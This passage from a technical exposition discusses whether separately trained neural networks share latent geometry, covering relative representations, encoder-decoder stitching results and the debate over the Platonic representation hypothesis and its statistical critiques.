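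These results are evidence that the models' outputs match. Since the noise plays the same role in each model, a direction in the noise that makes a face smile in one should probably do so in another trained on the same faces, though the individual noise values have no labels to carry over. The results don't show that the networks' internal activations match. Two networks can compute nearly the same function with quite different units, so anyone who had labeled the units of one model's h-space would have to check the labels again in the next. The sparse autoencoders described earlier add another source of variation, because the units they learn or select can depend on the random seed.

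### Joining separately trained autoencoders

Autoencoders trained from different random starts agree mainly in the geometry of their latent spaces. In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained an autoencoder with a two-dimensional latent space on handwritten digits several times. The codes were in different places each time, but the distances between them were approximately the same, as if the latent space had been rotated or reflected.

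One way to compare codes from different training runs is to choose some training examples as anchors and describe each input by its relative code, the cosines of the angles between its code and the anchors' codes. Suppose an input has the code (3, 4) and two anchors have the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1). The relative code is then (0.6, 0.8). If another training run rotates the latent space by 90°, the codes become (−4, 3), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), but the relative code is still (0.6, 0.8).

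Scaling all coordinates by the same factor also leaves relative codes unchanged, but scaling only one does not. Doubling the first coordinate turns the three codes into (6, 4), (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the relative code into about (0.83, 0.55). The identifiability theorems treat two codes that differ only in this way as the same, so agreement between relative codes is a stricter requirement in this respect. Shifting the whole latent space can also change relative codes. Moschella and colleagues rely on many networks having centred codes.

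To test the idea, they connected the encoder from one training run to the decoder from another, without further training. They did this on four image data sets, with five seeds for each model.

| Model | Codes | Error, same run | Error, joined runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| autoencoder | ordinary | 1.58 | 100.56 |
| autoencoder | relative | 2.78 | 8.16 |
| VAE | ordinary | 2.84 | 91.27 |
| VAE | relative | 5.22 | 14.97 |

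With ordinary codes, joining two runs failed completely. A joined VAE still drew plausible pictures, but the wrong ones. Anyone who carried coordinate names from one VAE to another could therefore be misled, because the traversals would look sensible even though the names were wrong. With relative codes the error was much smaller, but still about three times as high as within a single run.

The networks with relative codes were trained on them from the start, so their success shows that such codes can make models compatible, but it isn't direct evidence that ordinary autoencoders already share a geometry. The best evidence for that is the experiment with two coordinates and a similar one on word embeddings, which represent words as vectors. Moschella and colleagues took two sets of embeddings trained on different texts and converted them to relative codes after training, using 300 anchor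 words. The average cosine between a word's two vectors rose from 0.01 to 0.86.

This suggests that explanations based on a code's neighbours should carry over better between training runs than names given to coordinates. The training task still has to be the same, since Crabbé and van der Schaar found that encoders trained for different tasks hardly agreed on which images were related.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

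In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed a much broader form of shared geometry, in which networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on the same statistical model of the world. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Images and texts are like the shadows, and networks that learn from either would come to represent the same reality behind them.

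One way to compare two models is to check whether they place the same inputs close together. For each input, the overlap is the fraction of its k nearest neighbours that are the same in both models. If k = 10 and the two lists of neighbours share four inputs, the overlap is 0.4. The measure doesn't compare coordinates between models, so it works even when their codes have different lengths.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the representations of those that performed well on a range of tasks were more similar to one another than the representations of those that performed badly. They also compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the captions it represented as similar matched the pictures that a vision model represented as similar.

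Huh and colleagues suggest several reasons why representations converge. Fewer representations can solve many tasks than can solve a few, so models that learn more tasks have fewer options. Large networks can also represent more functions, so they are more likely to reach the best solution, while small ones reach different approximations. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that differences between kinds of data may prevent full convergence. Touch, for example, gives information about an object's shape but not its colour.

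Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. One reason is that their codes are longer. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure, compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs in two models. For 1,000 inputs with random codes, CKA is about 0.09 if each code has 100 numbers and about 0.5 if each has 1,000. Another measure, the share of each input's k nearest neighbours that two models have in common, doesn't have this problem, because its expected value for unrelated codes is k/(n − 1) for n inputs, whatever the length of the codes.

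The number of layers can also raise the reported similarity between two networks, because researchers often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 chances for a high score, and two 40-layer networks give 1,600.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the data. They pair each picture with a random caption, calculate the score again, and repeat this many times to see what scores arise by chance. When a study reports the highest score over all layers, they take the highest score for each shuffle too. A real score counts only if it exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones.

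After this correction, the convergence trend in CKA and similar measures largely disappeared. Vision and language models still had overlapping neighbours, but the distances to those neighbours didn't match. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an Aristotelian hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on a common overall geometry.

This isn't settled. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) showed that correcting the highest score over layers can itself remove the trend in CKA, so wider convergence remains possible. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so their different results need not reflect a difference between local and global structure.

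Some of the similarity may come from the architecture rather than from training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. This comparison uses CKA, so Gröger and colleagues' results are a reason for caution here too.

Even real agreement between networks wouldn't show what their codes represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem, an old difficulty in philosophy. If an animal has the same internal state when it sees a horse and when it sees a cow in the dark, does that state represent only horses, or both? If the same state occurred in two networks for exactly the same inputs, the question would still be open. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that codes for different kinds of data align, but rejects the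 idea that they converge on reality, since reality isn't itself a representation.

The hypothesis doesn't concern coordinates, which matters more to someone interpreting a model. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) describes it as convergence "up to some transform", and the transform can be a rotation. Each input could therefore have exactly the same neighbours in two models, even if one model has readable coordinates and the other's coordinates mix every factor.

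There is some evidence that models share individual units or directions. Dravid and colleagues, cited by Huh and colleagues, found neurons that respond to the same patterns across a range of vision models. In the study of chest scans described earlier, a GAN and a VAE shared eight interpretable directions, though this rested on one person's judgement of what the directions meant.
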